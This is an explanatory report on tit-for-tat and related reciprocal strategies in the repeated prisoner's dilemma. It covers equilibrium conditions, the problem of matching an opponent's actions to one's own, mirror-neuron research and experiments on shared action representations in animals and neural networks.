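# Reciprocal strategies in repeated games among agents that represent opponents' actions as they represent their own

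## Repeated games, tit-for-tat and what copying requires

In game theory, a player with a reciprocal strategy treats an opponent according to how that opponent has behaved. In the best-known example, tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then does whatever the opponent did in the previous round. Tit-for-tat became famous in the early 1980s, when it won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

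Tit-for-tat is simple to state, but an agent can copy its opponent's action only if it can recognise that action as one it could take itself. This report therefore covers how to build an agent that matches an opponent's actions to its own and chooses a response, how to check whether opponents can exploit it, how to train agents to reciprocate, and how to test them against many kinds of opponent, from hand-written programs to language models.

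### The prisoner's dilemma

To specify a game, as Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, puts it, one names the players, their choices, the outcomes that those choices jointly produce, and the payoffs attached to the outcomes. The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker later supplied the name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. With the payoffs that most of the literature uses, the game looks like this (the player's payoff comes first in each cell, the opponent's second):

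| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are the temptation T for defecting alone (5), the reward R for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment P for mutual defection (1), and the "sucker's payoff" S for cooperating alone (0).

The payoffs have to meet two conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, creates the dilemma because each player does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The second, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game repeats. It ensures that two players who cooperate in every round earn more than two who take turns exploiting each other. Here turn-takers get 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, against 3 for steady cooperation. If T were 7, the first condition would still hold, but turn-taking would average 3.5, more than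 steady cooperation. Many authors exclude such games, but *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) includes them. In its simulations of evolving strategies, large populations with high mutation rates reached full cooperation in games where that gave the highest payoff, and alternation in games where alternation did.

A simpler version, the donation game, has two parameters. Cooperating lowers the actor's payoff by c and raises the other player's by a larger amount b, while defecting changes neither. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Both conditions hold whenever b > c > 0. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, class it as an additive game, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of one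 part that depends only on their own action and another that depends only on their opponent's. Total payoffs in such a game depend on how often each player cooperates and not on which actions coincide, which makes the algebra much easier.

The game with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not a donation game. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) but only 1 against a defector (1 instead of 0), whereas in a donation game it always gains c. Results proved for donation games therefore need checking before they are applied to the standard payoffs.

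### One round, and then an unknown number

Suppose the players meet only once. If the opponent cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the opponent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is better in both cases, so a player does not need to guess what the other will do, or even know the other's payoffs.

A *best response* to an opponent's strategy earns at least as much against it as any other strategy would. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined the idea for any number of players and pointed out that no equilibrium can include a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. In a single prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is dominated, so mutual defection is the only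 equilibrium. One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10. Each player gets −1 in equilibrium, although both would get 1 if they cooperated.

In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that fixes what to do after every possible history of play. Even a six-round game has 1,365 histories at which a player might have to move (one before the first round, four after it, sixteen after the second, and so on), and a full strategy specifies a move for each. Most of the strategies that people study ignore nearly all of the history.

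Repeating a prisoner's dilemma is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know there will be exactly six rounds, they face a single prisoner's dilemma in the sixth and defect, because nothing they do then can affect the future. Since they will defect in the sixth round whatever happens in the fifth, they defect in the fifth too, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, rests on strong assumptions, including that each player keeps expecting the other to reason this way even after a long run of mutual cooperation that the reasoning had ruled out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of known length behave much as they do in games of unknown length until the last few rounds.

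The usual way around the problem is to leave the number of rounds open. After every round there is a fixed chance, the *continuation probability* δ, that another round follows. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) uses this set-up for the donation game. At δ = 0 the game is played only once, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. As δ rises, future payoffs matter more.

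Suppose a player faces an opponent who plays tit-for-tat, and each round is followed by another with probability δ. The second round then takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. A player who always cooperates can expect a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, when the game lasts ten rounds on average, cooperating yields 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.3, the totals are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter defection. Tit-for-tat can therefore be an equilibrium with itself only when the continuation probability is high enough.

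Backward induction cannot start when δ is constant, because no round is ever known to be the last. This is true even if the game is likely to be short. At δ = 0.9, the chance of reaching round 100 is about 3 in 100,000, but players who reached it would still not know it to be the last. If the players knew of a round beyond which the game could not go, they could reason back from it to the present, however remote it was.

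Repeated play does not make cooperation inevitable. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium at any δ, since neither gains by cooperating alone. A family of results known as the folk theorem shows that, with enough repetition, equilibria also exist for a whole range of average payoffs above the payoff from mutual defection. Conditional cooperation is therefore possible, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it over the alternatives. Nowak describes cooperation in evolving populations as repeatedly breaking down and having to be rebuilt.

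### Six rounds of tit-for-tat

Here is how tit-for-tat performs in games that end after six rounds, when the players did not know in advance that they would. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Opponent | Tit-for-tat's moves | Opponent's moves | Tit-for-tat's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | 18 | 18 |
| Unconditional defector | C D D D D D | D D D D D D | 5 | 10 |
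| Another tit-for-tat player | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | 18 | 18 |

The tit-for-tat player never finishes ahead. It ties twice and loses once, by the 5 points the defector gains in the first round. The defector still ends with only 10 points, whereas a cooperator in its place would have scored 18. Two unconditional defectors would have scored 6 each. Any merit tit-for-tat has must therefore lie in its total score across many opponents.

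The opening move also matters. If one of two tit-for-tat players starts with D and each then copies the other's last move, they take turns defecting. After six rounds, each has 15 instead of the 18 they would have had if both had always cooperated, and following the rule will never bring them back to steady cooperation.

Some games have no action that could sensibly be called cooperative, so a player can't follow the instruction to begin by cooperating. For that reason, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, define tit-for-tat by its copying step alone. The player's first action is arbitrary, and in each later round the player takes the action that the opponent took in the previous round.

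### What "do what the other did" assumes

Duersch and colleagues write the rule as yₜ = xₜ₋₁, where x is the opponent's action and y is the tit-for-tat player's. The equation makes sense only because their model assumes that both players have the same set of actions. Nearly every formal treatment assumes this too, but it is hard to notice in the table above because both columns contain only C and D.

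Lesigang and colleagues begin their model with one set of actions for the player and another for the opponent, and only later assume that the two sets coincide. With separate sets, a player can still react to what the opponent did. A *reactive strategy*, which depends only on the opponent's previous action, is then a lookup table that lists the player's response to each of the opponent's actions, or the probability of each response. But the player cannot copy the opponent without an additional mapping that takes each of the opponent's actions to one of the player's own.

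An example in the encyclopedia entry on the dilemma shows this, although the entry uses it for another purpose. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one; each would most like to have both. Each may keep the cap or hand it over, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Bill hands over his blue cap. Rose can do the same if the action is described as "giving the other person the cap one started with", but not if it is described as handing over Bill's blue cap. To reach the more general description, Rose has to look at the exchange from Bill's side and find the position in it that corresponds to her own. This is a *role swap*, which means re-describing a situation from the opponent's side so that the opponent's action can be read as if it were one's own. *Shared action categories* are labels, such as "give" and "keep", that an agent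 applies both to its own actions and to its opponent's.

An agent that plays only one fixed game does not need to work out how its opponent's actions correspond to its own. For Bill and Rose, a programmer could write the table by hand (if he gives, give; if he keeps, keep), and the resulting program would be indistinguishable from one that worked out the correspondence for itself. But the programmer has then done the matching, and must do it again for the next game. To reciprocate in situations nobody has tabulated, an agent has to find the correspondence on its own.

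To copy an opponent, an agent also has to match each of the opponent's actions to the correct action of its own. With two actions on each side, there are four fixed ways to respond to an opponent's last move: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, or do the opposite. Swapping the labels on the opponent's actions turns imitation into its opposite. An agent with these labels swapped would read each defection as cooperation and cooperate in return. Over six rounds against an unconditional defector, it would score 0 and its opponent 30, even though it would be following tit-for-tat exactly according to its own records.

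### Action, policy and motive

Tit-for-tat uses only the opponent's last action, but an agent may represent more than that. It may represent the opponent's policy, which is the rule that produced the action and would have produced others in other circumstances. If the opponent has a motive for following that rule, something it is trying to achieve or respect, the agent may represent that too.

In the six-round games, the tit-for-tat player sees six cooperative moves from both the unconditional cooperator and another tit-for-tat player, though their policies are very different. Someone who knew the policies could defect throughout against the unconditional cooperator, earning 30, and keep cooperating with the tit-for-tat player, against whom constant defection earns only 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tit-for-tat cannot distinguish between any two strategies that are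 never the first to defect, so it misses the chance to exploit unconditional cooperators. A player could test an opponent by defecting, but this can lower the player's score because some opponents play "grim trigger", which answers a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

Inferring motives goes further beyond the evidence. The same encyclopedia entry discusses David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens a day apart and who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. If the first farmer helps and the second then helps in return, both actions appear as "cooperate" in a payoff table, but we might call the first action generous or calculated and would more likely call the second fair.

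Tit-for-tat only needs to label an opponent's last action as cooperation or defection, but such labels are not enough to predict what the opponent will do once the game changes. For example, two agents might both answer cooperation with cooperation for a hundred rounds, one because it expects to profit from future rounds and the other because it thinks that help deserves help. An observer could not tell from those rounds which agent was which. If both agents then learn that the next round is the last, the first no longer has a reason to cooperate, while the second has the same reason as before.

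## Representing the opponent's actions in one's own categories

In Axelrod's second tournament, the entrants never had to match their opponents' actions to their own. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the surviving Fortran code of the 63 entries and ran it again. Each entry is a function with six inputs: the opponent's previous move (J), the turn number (M), the two players' scores (K and L), a random number (R) and the player's own previous move (JA). In the inputs and the output alike, 0 means cooperate and 1 means defect. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, comes down to one assignment:

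`k92r = j`

The function K92R returns the opponent's last move as the player's next one, because a Fortran function returns the value its name holds when it finishes. The entry opens with cooperation without a separate instruction because the surrounding program sets both previous moves to 0 before the first round, and copying a 0 yields cooperation.

One assignment is enough because Axelrod had already sorted both players' moves into shared action categories.

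### Seeing the move from the other side

Each Fortran entry receives the game from its own side, with the opponent's move always in the variable J. An outside observer would more naturally write each round as a pair with player 1's action first, as van Eijck (2013) does in *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic*. In tit-for-tat for player 2, the second member of each pair repeats the first member of the previous pair. Van Eijck gets the same strategy for player 1 by swapping the members of every pair.

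This is the simplest possible role swap, and it works because both players have the same two actions and the payoff table looks the same from either side. (An agent that can swap roles could also run its own policy on the swapped scene to predict what the opponent will do next, which is a different use of the same ability.)

Van Eijck describes tit-for-tat as a way of rewarding and punishing, and notes that in the prisoner's dilemma it is equivalent to a "copycat" rule of repeating the opponent's last move. The two rules differ when the same movement is a reward if one player makes it and a punishment if the other does.

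Research on imitation has long had to deal with actions that can be matched in more than one way, because animals and robots have bodies and stand in different places. If a person facing you raises her left arm, you could copy her by raising your left arm or, as her mirror image would, your right. If she picks up a brush, you could pick up the same brush or another like it. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, use these examples to show that even two people with similar bodies have several ways to match each other's behaviour. In the general task, which they call the *correspondence problem*, an agent observes a model pass through a series of subgoals and must find actions that take its own, possibly very different, body through corresponding subgoals from a corresponding starting point.

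### The same movement with the opposite effect

Suppose Bill and Rose, who had the caps in the earlier example, sit face to face, each with a lever. In every round, each pushes their lever to their own left or right. Bill sends water to Rose's garden by pushing right, and Rose sends water to Bill's garden by pushing left. Sending water counts as cooperating, with the standard payoffs.

If Bill pushes right, Rose has two ways to do the same. Matching by movement, she pushes right and sends nothing. Matching by effect, she pushes left and sends water. Now let Bill play tit-for-tat by effect while Rose plays it by movement, and let both send water in the first round:

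| Round | Bill pushes | Rose pushes | Who sends water | Bill's payoff | Rose's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | left | both | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | right | right | Bill | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | left | right | neither | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | left | left | Rose | 5 | 0 |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, and the cycle continues. Each player averages 2.25 per round instead of 3, which is what they would expect if both chose by tossing a coin. Each could honestly claim to be playing tit-for-tat without a mistake.

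Rose would have done well here to act as Bill's mirror image, but only because both levers happen to send water when pushed towards the same side of the room. If one lever were built the other way round, mirroring would fail, and moving her right hand when he moved his would work instead. Matching the effect of his action works with either design.

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn give a formal condition for a correspondence between two agents. A correspondence pairs the agents' states and also pairs their sequences of actions. If the agents start in paired states and carry out paired actions, they must end in paired states. Suppose we pair "Rose has received Bill's water" with "Bill has received Rose's water", and likewise for not receiving it. Bill's push to the right then has to be paired with Rose's push to the left, because pairing it with her push to the right would lead to states that are not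 paired. If we instead pair the positions of the levers, "Bill's lever is at his right" with "Rose's lever is at her right", then matching actions by movement satisfies the condition.

So the condition rules out inconsistent correspondences but doesn't determine which consistent one to use. In their account, that choice depends on an error measure of how far the copy departs from the original. The measure can leave out states, so that only the movements matter, or leave out actions, so that only the resulting states matter. It can also apply to every step or only to the end result.

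A reciprocating agent can classify an action by how it affects the other player's payoff. In the lever game, a player who cooperates instead of defecting raises the opponent's payoff by 3 if the opponent cooperates (from 0 to 3) and by 4 if the opponent defects (from 1 to 5). Cooperating benefits the opponent in both cases, so two labels, "helps" and "does not help", are enough.

The size of an action's effect becomes a problem when the players are unequal. If one push of Bill's lever delivers four litres of water and one push of Rose's delivers two, she has to push twice to return the same benefit. The formal definition allows for this by pairing sequences of actions as well as single actions. The mathematics does not determine whether she ought to return equal water or equal effort. Some methods avoid this question by assuming that the players are symmetric. One example is the niceness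 network, a learned measure of helpfulness used for long tasks.

### Actions that only one player has

Sometimes a movement has no counterpart in the other body. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn point out that a correspondence may be partial. For example, a robot can copy a person's waving arms with a mapping that leaves out the legs, which the robot may not have. A correspondence may also be many-to-one or one-to-many, since a robot can nod recognisably with more or fewer neck joints than a person. They cite Louis Herman's experiments, in which dolphins used their tails to imitate a human trainer's raised legs and their pectoral fins to imitate waving forearms.

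*Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, presents JABBERWOCKY, a system that uses recordings of a human demonstrator to generate matching actions for robots with different bodies. Which actions count as a match depends on the metric chosen.

Tit-for-tat doesn't specify a response when a player has no equivalent of the opponent's action. If Bill pulls a lever that waters Rose's garden, and Rose has apples but no lever, she can't "do what Bill did" unless his action is described more broadly, perhaps as "giving the other person something useful". Broader categories cover more cases, but they also discard differences that might matter. An opponent who knew that any gift counted as cooperation could give one apple in return for enough water for a whole garden.

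### What mirror neurons show

In a brain, shared action categories would require cells or patterns of activity that respond to an action whoever performs it. In 1992 researchers reported such cells, now called *mirror neurons*, in the premotor cortex of macaques. They fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another individual do so. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls mirror neurons strictly congruent if they respond to performing and seeing the same act, such as a grip between thumb and index finger. Broadly congruent ones respond to performing one act and seeing a similar one, such as grasping with the whole hand or the mouth. The broadly congruent cells look more like shared action categories, because each responds to several movements that are the same kind of action.

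The coding is only partly abstract, though. Many mirror neurons respond more strongly when the monkey sees the action from a particular viewpoint, and fewer respond to a filmed action than to a live one. Early studies found no response to grasping with tools, but later work found that extensive training could produce one.

Scientists disagree about what mirror neurons contribute. On one view, they turn the sight of an action into motor knowledge, which lets an observer understand the actor's intention. Some of these cells fire more strongly when a monkey grasps food to eat it than when it grasps an object to put it somewhere, and they show the same difference when the monkey watches these actions. Critics object that a single movement can serve many intentions (the "one-to-many problem"), so replaying the movement cannot reveal which one the actor had. Defenders answer that the details of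 a movement carry information about its purpose. Scientists also disagree about how the cells come to link seeing an action with performing it. Some argue that the links form through learning, when an individual repeatedly sees and performs an action at the same time.

The one-to-many problem matters even for tit-for-tat, which ignores intentions. Reaching for a piece of food may be the start of giving it or of keeping it, and a category based on the reach alone would not distinguish the two. The recordings concern recognition and do not show whether an animal that recognises an action will reciprocate it.

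### Copying when it costs money

If seeing an action primes the observer to perform it, people might copy opponents even when copying makes them lose. Belot, Crawford and Heyes tested this in *Players of Matching Pennies automatically imitate opponents’ gestures against strong incentives*, with 54 Oxford students in groups of three, two playing and one umpiring. At the count of three, each player showed an open or a closed hand. One player won 10p if the gestures matched, and the other won 10p if they differed. One of the two wore a blindfold. They were supposed to move together, but the blindfolded player sometimes moved slightly early, which gave the sighted player a chance to react.

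Sighted players matched the other player's gesture in 52.13% of games when they were trying to match and in 50.69% when they were trying not to. To separate deliberate responses from automatic ones, the researchers assumed that the sighted player had time to respond deliberately in a fraction p of games, had time only to copy automatically in a fraction q, and otherwise chose at random. The matching rate should then be 0.5 + p/2 + q/2 for players trying to match and 0.5 − p/2 + q/2 for players trying not to. The difference between these rates gives p = 1.44%, and their sum gives q = 2.82%. Automatic copying appeared mainly in the first ten games of each twenty-game round, and responses that followed the incentives appeared in the last ten.

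These effects are small, and the 50.69% on its own is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Each student played 40 games while sighted and trying to mismatch, so winning 49.31% of them instead of half cost about 3p. *An empirical analysis of the methodology of automatic imitation research* (Aczel, Kekecs and colleagues, 2015) also casts doubt on the finding. The researchers filmed players, judged more than 80% of the data irrelevant to automatic behaviour, and found no automatic imitation in the rest. They did find that gestures shown earlier affected what players did, which could bias this kind of experiment.

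Even if automatic copying is real, a player who copies in matching pennies is not returning a favour, because the game has no cooperative action. Belot and colleagues suggest how copying could matter in a prisoner's dilemma. If the second player to move copies the first without thinking, the first player in effect chooses between mutual cooperation, worth 3 under the standard payoffs, and mutual defection, worth 1, and so should cooperate even in a single round. Their experiment did not test this argument, which assumes that the second player can copy cooperation by reflex, like a hand gesture.

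### Shared representations in artificial networks

An engineer can train a shared representation directly. In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with two separately trained models, one that recognises actions in video and one that controls a simulated robot arm. They fitted a linear map from each model's internal activity into a common space and checked how often a watched action was closest in that space to the same action performed. This happened more than 60% of the time, although nothing in the original training had linked the two models.

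They then trained both models together, adding a penalty that pulled watched and performed versions of the same action together and pushed different actions apart. Across 18 manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or stacking cups, average recognition accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.9% and the robot's average success rate rose from 85.3% to 88.8%.

The results depended on which actions counted as the same. With the default settings, they were best when the researchers paired examples that shared an instruction, such as "open the top drawer", even if the scenes differed. When the researchers paired everything in a broader class, so that opening the top drawer counted as the same action as opening the bottom one, recognition fell to 71.6% and success to 85.7%, almost as low as without the penalty. Rose faced the same trade-off with her apples, but here it can be measured. The videos showed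 demonstrations from the same simulated benchmark in which the robot worked, so matching them did not require a role swap between opponents. The experiment had no second player, so it could not test reciprocity.

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, comes closer to a social situation. In the paper's game, two characters, Frog and Toad, must both keep moving forward. Each loses energy on rough ground and gets stuck when it runs out. Either can give up one unit of energy so that the other gains two. Wyrick labelled about six million game states with the best action for Frog, trained small networks in 50 configurations to predict that action, and saved over 3,500 snapshots of the networks during training.

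Wyrick looked for mirror-like units by measuring how much each unit's average activity increased when only Frog was stuck and when only Toad was stuck, compared with when neither was. Each unit's score was the smaller of the two increases, so a unit had to respond to both characters to score well. In one network with 92.1% accuracy, four of the 17 units in the first layer fitted this pattern. One of them had an average activity of 0.003 when neither character was stuck and about 0.04 when Toad was, with a similar increase for Frog.

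The pathway that relied most on mirror-like units led almost entirely to the "leap" action, which gets Frog past rough ground. One pathway to "help" drew only on units that distinguished Toad's trouble from Frog's own, and another combined the two kinds. In this network, at least, a signal that someone was in trouble mostly led Frog to protect itself, and helping required a signal of *who* was in trouble. In the training run that Wyrick plots, mirror-like activity peaked early and then declined while the network's error kept falling.

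Wyrick regards the mixed pathway as a simple analogue of empathy. It is not reciprocity, because the network's input described only the current state of the game and did not record whether Toad had ever helped Frog. The network therefore could not return a favour, even if that were the best action.

### Keeping track of who acted

Changing one variable in the Fortran code would make the program stop reciprocating. If the line read `k92r = ja`, with JA in place of J, the program would copy its own last move instead of its opponent's. Since its first recorded move is a 0, it would cooperate forever, whatever the opponent did. Both variables encode cooperation and defection the same way and differ only in whose move they hold.

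An agent also cannot follow tit-for-tat if it remembers the labels but not whose action each one describes. A round in which it cooperated and the opponent defected leaves one "cooperate" and one "defect" in memory, and so does a round in which it defected and the opponent cooperated. Tit-for-tat requires it to defect after the first and cooperate after the second.

Brains seem to keep information about who acted in separate populations of cells. In *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, a review of recordings from monkeys, Ferrucci, Nougaret and colleagues (2021) observe that standard mirror neurons cannot provide this information. In one experiment they describe, two monkeys took turns choosing between coloured buttons, and each had to watch the other's successes and errors to know what to press on its own turn. Some neurons in the medial frontal cortex responded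 mainly when the monkey itself acted, and others mainly when its partner did. In a later experiment, most of these "partner" neurons became less active when a film of a monkey replaced the partner.

In *Neural activity in macaque medial frontal cortex represents others’ choices*, Falcone, Cirillo and colleagues (2017) had two macaques take turns with a human, and each monkey had to reject whatever target the human had just chosen. Some neurons tracked only the human's upcoming choice, while others changed their coding depending on whose turn it was. The task shows that an agent can need an accurate record of another's choice in order to choose differently.

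The most direct evidence about reciprocity comes from an experiment that Keren Haroush and Ziv Williams published in 2015. According to Harvard Medical School, pairs of rhesus monkeys played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for juice by choosing between two symbols whose meanings they had learned by experience. The monkeys defected more often than they cooperated, but they were more likely to cooperate after both had cooperated and less likely to do so after the partner had defected. When they sat in separate rooms or played against a computer, they cooperated less and were less likely to reciprocate after mutual cooperation.

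The researchers recorded 353 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, and about half responded during the task. In a quarter of those, activity differed according to the monkey's own choice. In a third, it differed according to the partner's choice, which the monkey had not yet seen. Ferrucci and colleagues stress that these were distinct groups of cells. The researchers could predict the partner's choice from the second group's activity about as well as an algorithm could from the animals' past choices. Temporarily disrupting the region made the monkeys cooperate less, and reduced reciprocal cooperation in particular. Since the disruption affected the whole region, it doesn't show that the cells that tracked the partner's choice were responsible.

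Other brain areas are probably involved. *Neuronal correlates of strategic cooperation in monkeys* (2020) used the game of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Neurons in part of the temporal lobe signalled the payoffs, the other player's intentions and predictions about that player. Some responded selectively to rewards obtained by cooperating.

An agent that represents its opponent's actions in the same categories as its own, and has a record of who did what, can copy its opponent very easily, but it need not. All the entries in Axelrod's tournament received both players' moves, correctly labelled and coded in the same way. Danny Champion's entry cooperated for the first ten moves whatever its opponent did, and then began to play tit-for-tat. A program consisting of `k92r = 1` would have received the same information and defected every time.

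## Choosing a response rule and allowing for mistakes

An agent that has correctly labelled both players' last actions still needs a rule for what to do next. Each player has two actions, so a round has four possible outcomes, and a rule based only on the last round needs a response to each. There are sixteen deterministic rules of this kind, and many more if the agent can choose its action at random with set probabilities. The table shows three rules that game theorists have studied closely. The letter q stands for a probability that the agent's designer chooses.

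| Own last action, opponent's last action | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | C | C |
| C, D | D | C with probability q, otherwise D | D |
| D, C | C | C | D |
| D, D | D | C with probability q, otherwise D | C |

Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat are reactive strategies because the player's response doesn't depend on its own last action. If p is the probability that the player cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates after the opponent defects, tit-for-tat is (1, 0) and generous tit-for-tat is (1, q). With the standard payoffs, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, set q at 1/3, so the player forgives one defection in three on average.

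Under win-stay-lose-shift, a player repeats its last action if that action earned 5 or 3 (a win) and switches if it earned 1 or 0 (a loss). In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating exactly when the two players' last labels were the same. A player who can see its own payoffs can follow the rule without classifying the opponent's action. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, called the rule Pavlov and reported its unexpected success in simulations of evolving strategies.

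Contrite tit-for-tat depends on each player's *standing*, good or bad, which the last round's labels alone don't determine. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing. A player also keeps its good standing if it defects against an opponent in bad standing, because that retaliation is justified. Any other defection puts the player in bad standing. A contrite player defects only when its own standing is good and its opponent's is bad, so it accepts retaliation for its unjustified defections.

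Boerlijst and colleagues, who credit the rule to Robert Sugden, point out that an agent cannot work out standings from a fixed number of past moves. If two players have been taking turns to defect for a long time, only the one who defected first is at fault, and that first defection may be older than the moves the agent remembers. A contrite agent therefore has to keep a record of both players' standings and update it every round.

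### How likely the next round must be

When the continuation probability δ is high enough, constant cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat than constant defection does. To show that tit-for-tat against itself is a Nash equilibrium, we would also have to show that none of the infinitely many other plans earns more against tit-for-tat than cooperation does.

Fortunately, only one more matters. A tit-for-tat opponent looks at nothing but the player's last action, so the player gains nothing by taking account of anything else. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, prove a general version of this for very long games. Against an opponent who considers only the player's last n actions, some best response depends only on those same n actions and leaves nothing to chance. Against tit-for-tat, that leaves three plans:

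- Cooperating throughout yields R/(1 − δ).
- Defecting throughout yields T + δP/(1 − δ).
- Alternating, starting with a defection, yields T, S, T, S and so on, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating does at least as well as constant defection when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the standard payoffs. It does at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the same payoffs. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium when δ meets both conditions, so with these payoffs δ must be at least 2/3.

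At δ = 0.6, for example, a player facing tit-for-tat scores 7.8 points by alternating between defection and cooperation, compared with 7.5 by always cooperating and 6.5 by always defecting. The alternating player defects, cooperates during the one round of retaliation, and defects again when the opponent returns to cooperation. Comparing cooperation only with constant defection could therefore make tit-for-tat look safe when it is not.

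### Whether retaliation is worth carrying out

A Nash equilibrium only requires that neither player can gain by changing its whole plan at the start. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes never defect, so they can be in Nash equilibrium even if neither would want to retaliate against a defection. The stricter test of *subgame perfection* requires the players' strategies to be best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would produce only if someone made a mistake.

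Tit-for-tat players respond only to the last round, so four cases cover every history. In each case it is enough to compare following the rule with departing from it once and then returning to it. With the standard payoffs, the comparisons are:

| Player's and opponent's last actions | Total from following tit-for-tat | Total from departing once | Following is best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3/(1 − δ) | 5/(1 − δ²) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
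| C, D | 5/(1 − δ²) | 3/(1 − δ) | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| D, C | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | 1/(1 − δ) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| D, D | 1/(1 − δ) | 5δ/(1 − δ²) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

The top two rows together require δ to be exactly 2/3, and the bottom two require it to be exactly 1/4, so tit-for-tat is never subgame perfect with the standard payoffs.

In the second row, where the trouble is clearest, the opponent has just defected against a player who cooperated. If the player retaliates, the two will take turns defecting for the rest of the game. If the player cooperates instead, they return to mutual cooperation at once. Above δ = 2/3 the player does better by cooperating, even though the threat of retaliation deters defection at those same values of δ.

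With some other payoffs, tit-for-tat passes at a single value of δ. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* works through the four cases with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and shows that all four hold together only at δ = 1/2. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the general conditions, which imply that T + S must equal R + P. Payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 satisfy this equation (3 + 0 = 2 + 1), but 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not (5 + 0 ≠ 3 + 1). Every donation game satisfies it, with a required value of δ = c/b, or 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. At the required value, every sequence of actions is a best response to tit-for-tat, so a player does equally well whether or not they retaliate. Kalai and colleagues call such an equilibrium "in a sense, accidental".

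They also proved that changing the details of tit-for-tat will not help. Suppose one player is reactive, meaning that its strategy is deterministic and depends only on the opponent's past actions, however far back. If the pair of strategies stays subgame perfect as the opponent's δ varies over some range, both players must defect in every round. A reactive player ignores its own past actions, so two histories that differ only in those actions leave the opponent facing the same future. The opponent must then earn the same total after both. Totals can agree over a whole range of δ only if the payoffs agree in every round, so play must be the same after both histories. The reactive player's current action therefore cannot affect later play, and it does best to defect.

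A player can escape this result by taking its own past actions into account, as players do under win-stay-lose-shift and contrite tit-for-tat.

### When win-stay-lose-shift deters defection

Suppose two win-stay-lose-shift players have been cooperating and one defects, earning T. The labels now differ, so the opponent defects in the next round, and the defector does best to defect again and earn P. The labels then match, so the opponent returns to cooperating. Over the two rounds the defector earns T + δP instead of R + δR, so cooperation holds when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

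With the standard payoffs that ratio is 2/2, or 1, and δ is below 1 in any game that might end. At δ = 0.9, defecting yields 5.9 points over the two rounds and cooperating yields 5.7. The defector can repeat this small gain every two rounds because the opponent always resumes cooperation. In the donation game the condition becomes δ ≥ c/(b − c), which is 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1. If b is less than twice c, no value of δ is high enough.

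When win-stay-lose-shift meets this condition, it is also subgame perfect. After a round in which the labels differ, both players are supposed to defect for one round. A player who cooperates instead earns S rather than P and delays the return to cooperation, because the labels still differ. Retaliation is therefore worth carrying out, because it restores cooperation.

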